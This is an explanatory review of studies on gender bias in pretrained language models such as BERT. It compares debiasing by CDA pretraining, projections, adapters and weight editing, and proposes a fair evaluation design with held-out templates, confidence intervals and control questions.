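A model can pass a benchmark and still carry information that a later task could use. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) measured how easily a classifier could recover a person's gender from a model's hidden states for their biography. They trained the classifier on growing batches of biographies and counted the bits needed to record the correct labels, given its predictions. Without the hidden states, recording 1,000 two-option labels takes 1,000 bits. Compression is the number of bits needed without the hidden states divided by the number needed with them, so a higher value means gender is easier to recover.

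In the last layer of BERT-large, compression was 23.08, or about 43 bits per 1,000 labels. Pretraining the model on CDA text from the start reduced this to 11.98, or 83 bits. Further training on CDA text reduced it only to 20.34, or 49 bits. In the smaller BERT, adding dropout later raised compression slightly, from 23.47 to 24.63. Yet the two CDA versions of BERT-large had similar icat scores on StereoSet, 70.6 and 69.1.

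Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that debiasing during pretraining works better than "post-hoc" methods, by which they mean anything done after pretraining, including further training of all the weights. They did not test a projection or output layer on a frozen model, and the closest method they tested is ADELE, which trains adapters. Their result therefore compares early training with late training. The model pretrained with CDA also saw far more rebalanced text, so the amount of that text may matter as well as the timing.

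Gender can be recoverable from a model's representations without the model encoding a stereotype. Biographies normally contain "he" or "she", and a competent model should encode which one appears. The measure shows what information a later classifier could use, but a separate test is needed to show whether the classifier uses it unfairly.

### After training for a new task

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) ran such a test by fine-tuning BERT-large and ALBERT-large, with three corrections for gender bias, to predict professions from biographies and to detect toxic comments. One correction was pretraining on CDA text. Another, Context-debias, retrains the model to make words like "nurse" independent of gendered words. The third, SentenceDebias's projection, is the only one that changes no weights.

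One of the two fairness measures was the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises their true class, for instance how often it identifies a nurse as a nurse. None of the three corrections significantly narrowed this gap on its own. Removing or swapping gendered words in the fine-tuning data did, and the best results came from combining swapped fine-tuning data with CDA pretraining.

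The other measure was how much a prediction changes when the gendered words in a text are swapped. Only SentenceDebias significantly improved this measure. This makes sense because swapping "he" and "she" mostly moves the state along the direction that the projection removes. The gap in recognition also depends on subtler clues, such as the hobbies or workplaces that men and women mention. Tokpo and colleagues found that after SentenceDebias, a simple classifier could still tell which gender a stereotyped word belonged to, almost as accurately as before in ALBERT-large, although with less confidence.

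A projection can do better if the developer adapts it to the task. In *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then applied projections at several points inside it. "The doctor prepared a pie" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman prepared a pie", so the right answer is "neutral". Without a projection, BERT gave that answer in only 38% of such cases, and its answers for men and women agreed for 9.8% of occupations. The best projection raised these figures to 80% and 81%, but accuracy on ordinary inference questions fell from 88.9% to 83.7%.

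Dawkins and colleagues tried 74 settings and report the best test results, which probably overstates the gain. A plain SentenceDebias projection on the final sentence representation made almost no difference. The settings that did best on StereoSet were not the ones that did best on inference. Across the models, the rank correlation between the two bias measures was 0.04, so choosing a correction for inference by its StereoSet result would have been little better than choosing at random.

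### Do frozen corrections generalise worse?

Two of these studies directly compare correcting a frozen model with changing its weights, using unfamiliar material. Tokpo and colleagues found that neither approach narrowed the recognition gap after fine-tuning. The frozen-model correction, a projection, did better when they swapped gendered words, so retraining had no general advantage.

Chand and colleagues' results seem to favour changing the weights. BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score for the targeted bias in 72.5% of its runs. An instruction in the prompt did so in 45%, a projection in the last five layers in 42.5%, and a projection in one layer in 35%. A correction that moved scores up and down at random would lower them in about half of its runs. However, they trained BiasEdit on StereoSet, which they also used for scoring. They estimated the projection's direction from the final layer's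 states, but the one-layer version removed it from the layer before, where gender may lie along a different direction. BiasEdit also had by far the widest range of results, and one run that reduced an untargeted bias lowered the language modelling score by more than 20 points.

The other arguments against frozen corrections are inferred rather than tested. An output layer like REFINE-LM's would not affect a new classifier trained on the hidden states, because the classifier would bypass it. A projection can stay in place for the new task, but further training may move the information it targets to another direction. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that fine-tuning for profession prediction greatly reduced the gender information in the last layers, so a direction estimated beforehand may no longer fit.

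There is no similar reason to expect retraining to do better on new wordings and groups. FAST's small added layer kept working on reworded stereotypes, while BiasEdit's changes to the weights worked less consistently when synonyms replaced the original words. HEIMAT and DPO, which also change the weights, made some untargeted biases worse. FairSteer's detector, which works on a frozen model, was also unreliable on kinds of bias it had not been trained on. The range of the training material may matter more than where the correction is applied, but no study has varied the two separately.

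### A test to run

A fair test starts with one open model and uses the same training templates for every method. It could compare an output layer, a hidden-state projection, an adapter and full fine-tuning with the unmodified model. An adapter trained on the same sentences without debiasing would be a useful control, because extra training alone can change a bias score. Each method should get the same number of trial settings, chosen on separate development questions, and each trained method should run with several random seeds.

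The developer then holds out whole attributes and formats. With 60 occupations, for example, the developer could train on 40 and keep the other 20 for the test. If training uses fill-in-the-blank questions, the test should also include direct questions and short stories. The developer should ask every question with the names in both orders and with both positive and negative wording, and score each wording separately. At least one kind of bias, such as age, should appear only in the test.

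Test sentences that pair a group with a trait also need a version with the group swapped. In an example from Dawkins and colleagues, the first sentence states that half the human population is male, and BERT rates "They are considered aggressive" as a more likely next sentence than "They cry a lot". StereoSet would count this as a stereotype, but BERT's preference is almost the same with "female" in place of "male".

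To compare two methods, the developer subtracts one bias score from the other on each template and then averages the differences. For $T$ templates with average difference $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, the 95% interval is approximately

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Suppose that an adapter beats an output layer by an average of 0.04 over 40 held-out templates, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.07, which favours the adapter. If a developer compares many methods and groups, some intervals will exclude zero by chance, so the developer should choose the main comparison in advance.

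To test how debiasing carries over to a new task, the developer fine-tunes each corrected model on the same data, such as biographies labelled by profession. The developer should test the projection both with its original direction and with one re-estimated after fine-tuning.

Finally, every template needs control questions that have a right answer. If the text says "John has never driven, and Mary has driven a taxi for ten years", the good driver is Mary. In a matching version, the answer is John. A correction that makes the model decline to answer these questions, or makes both names equally likely, has failed, however low its bias score. Suppose that on 1,000 control questions a correction turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the loss is probably real. The developer should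 decide before testing how large a loss is acceptable.
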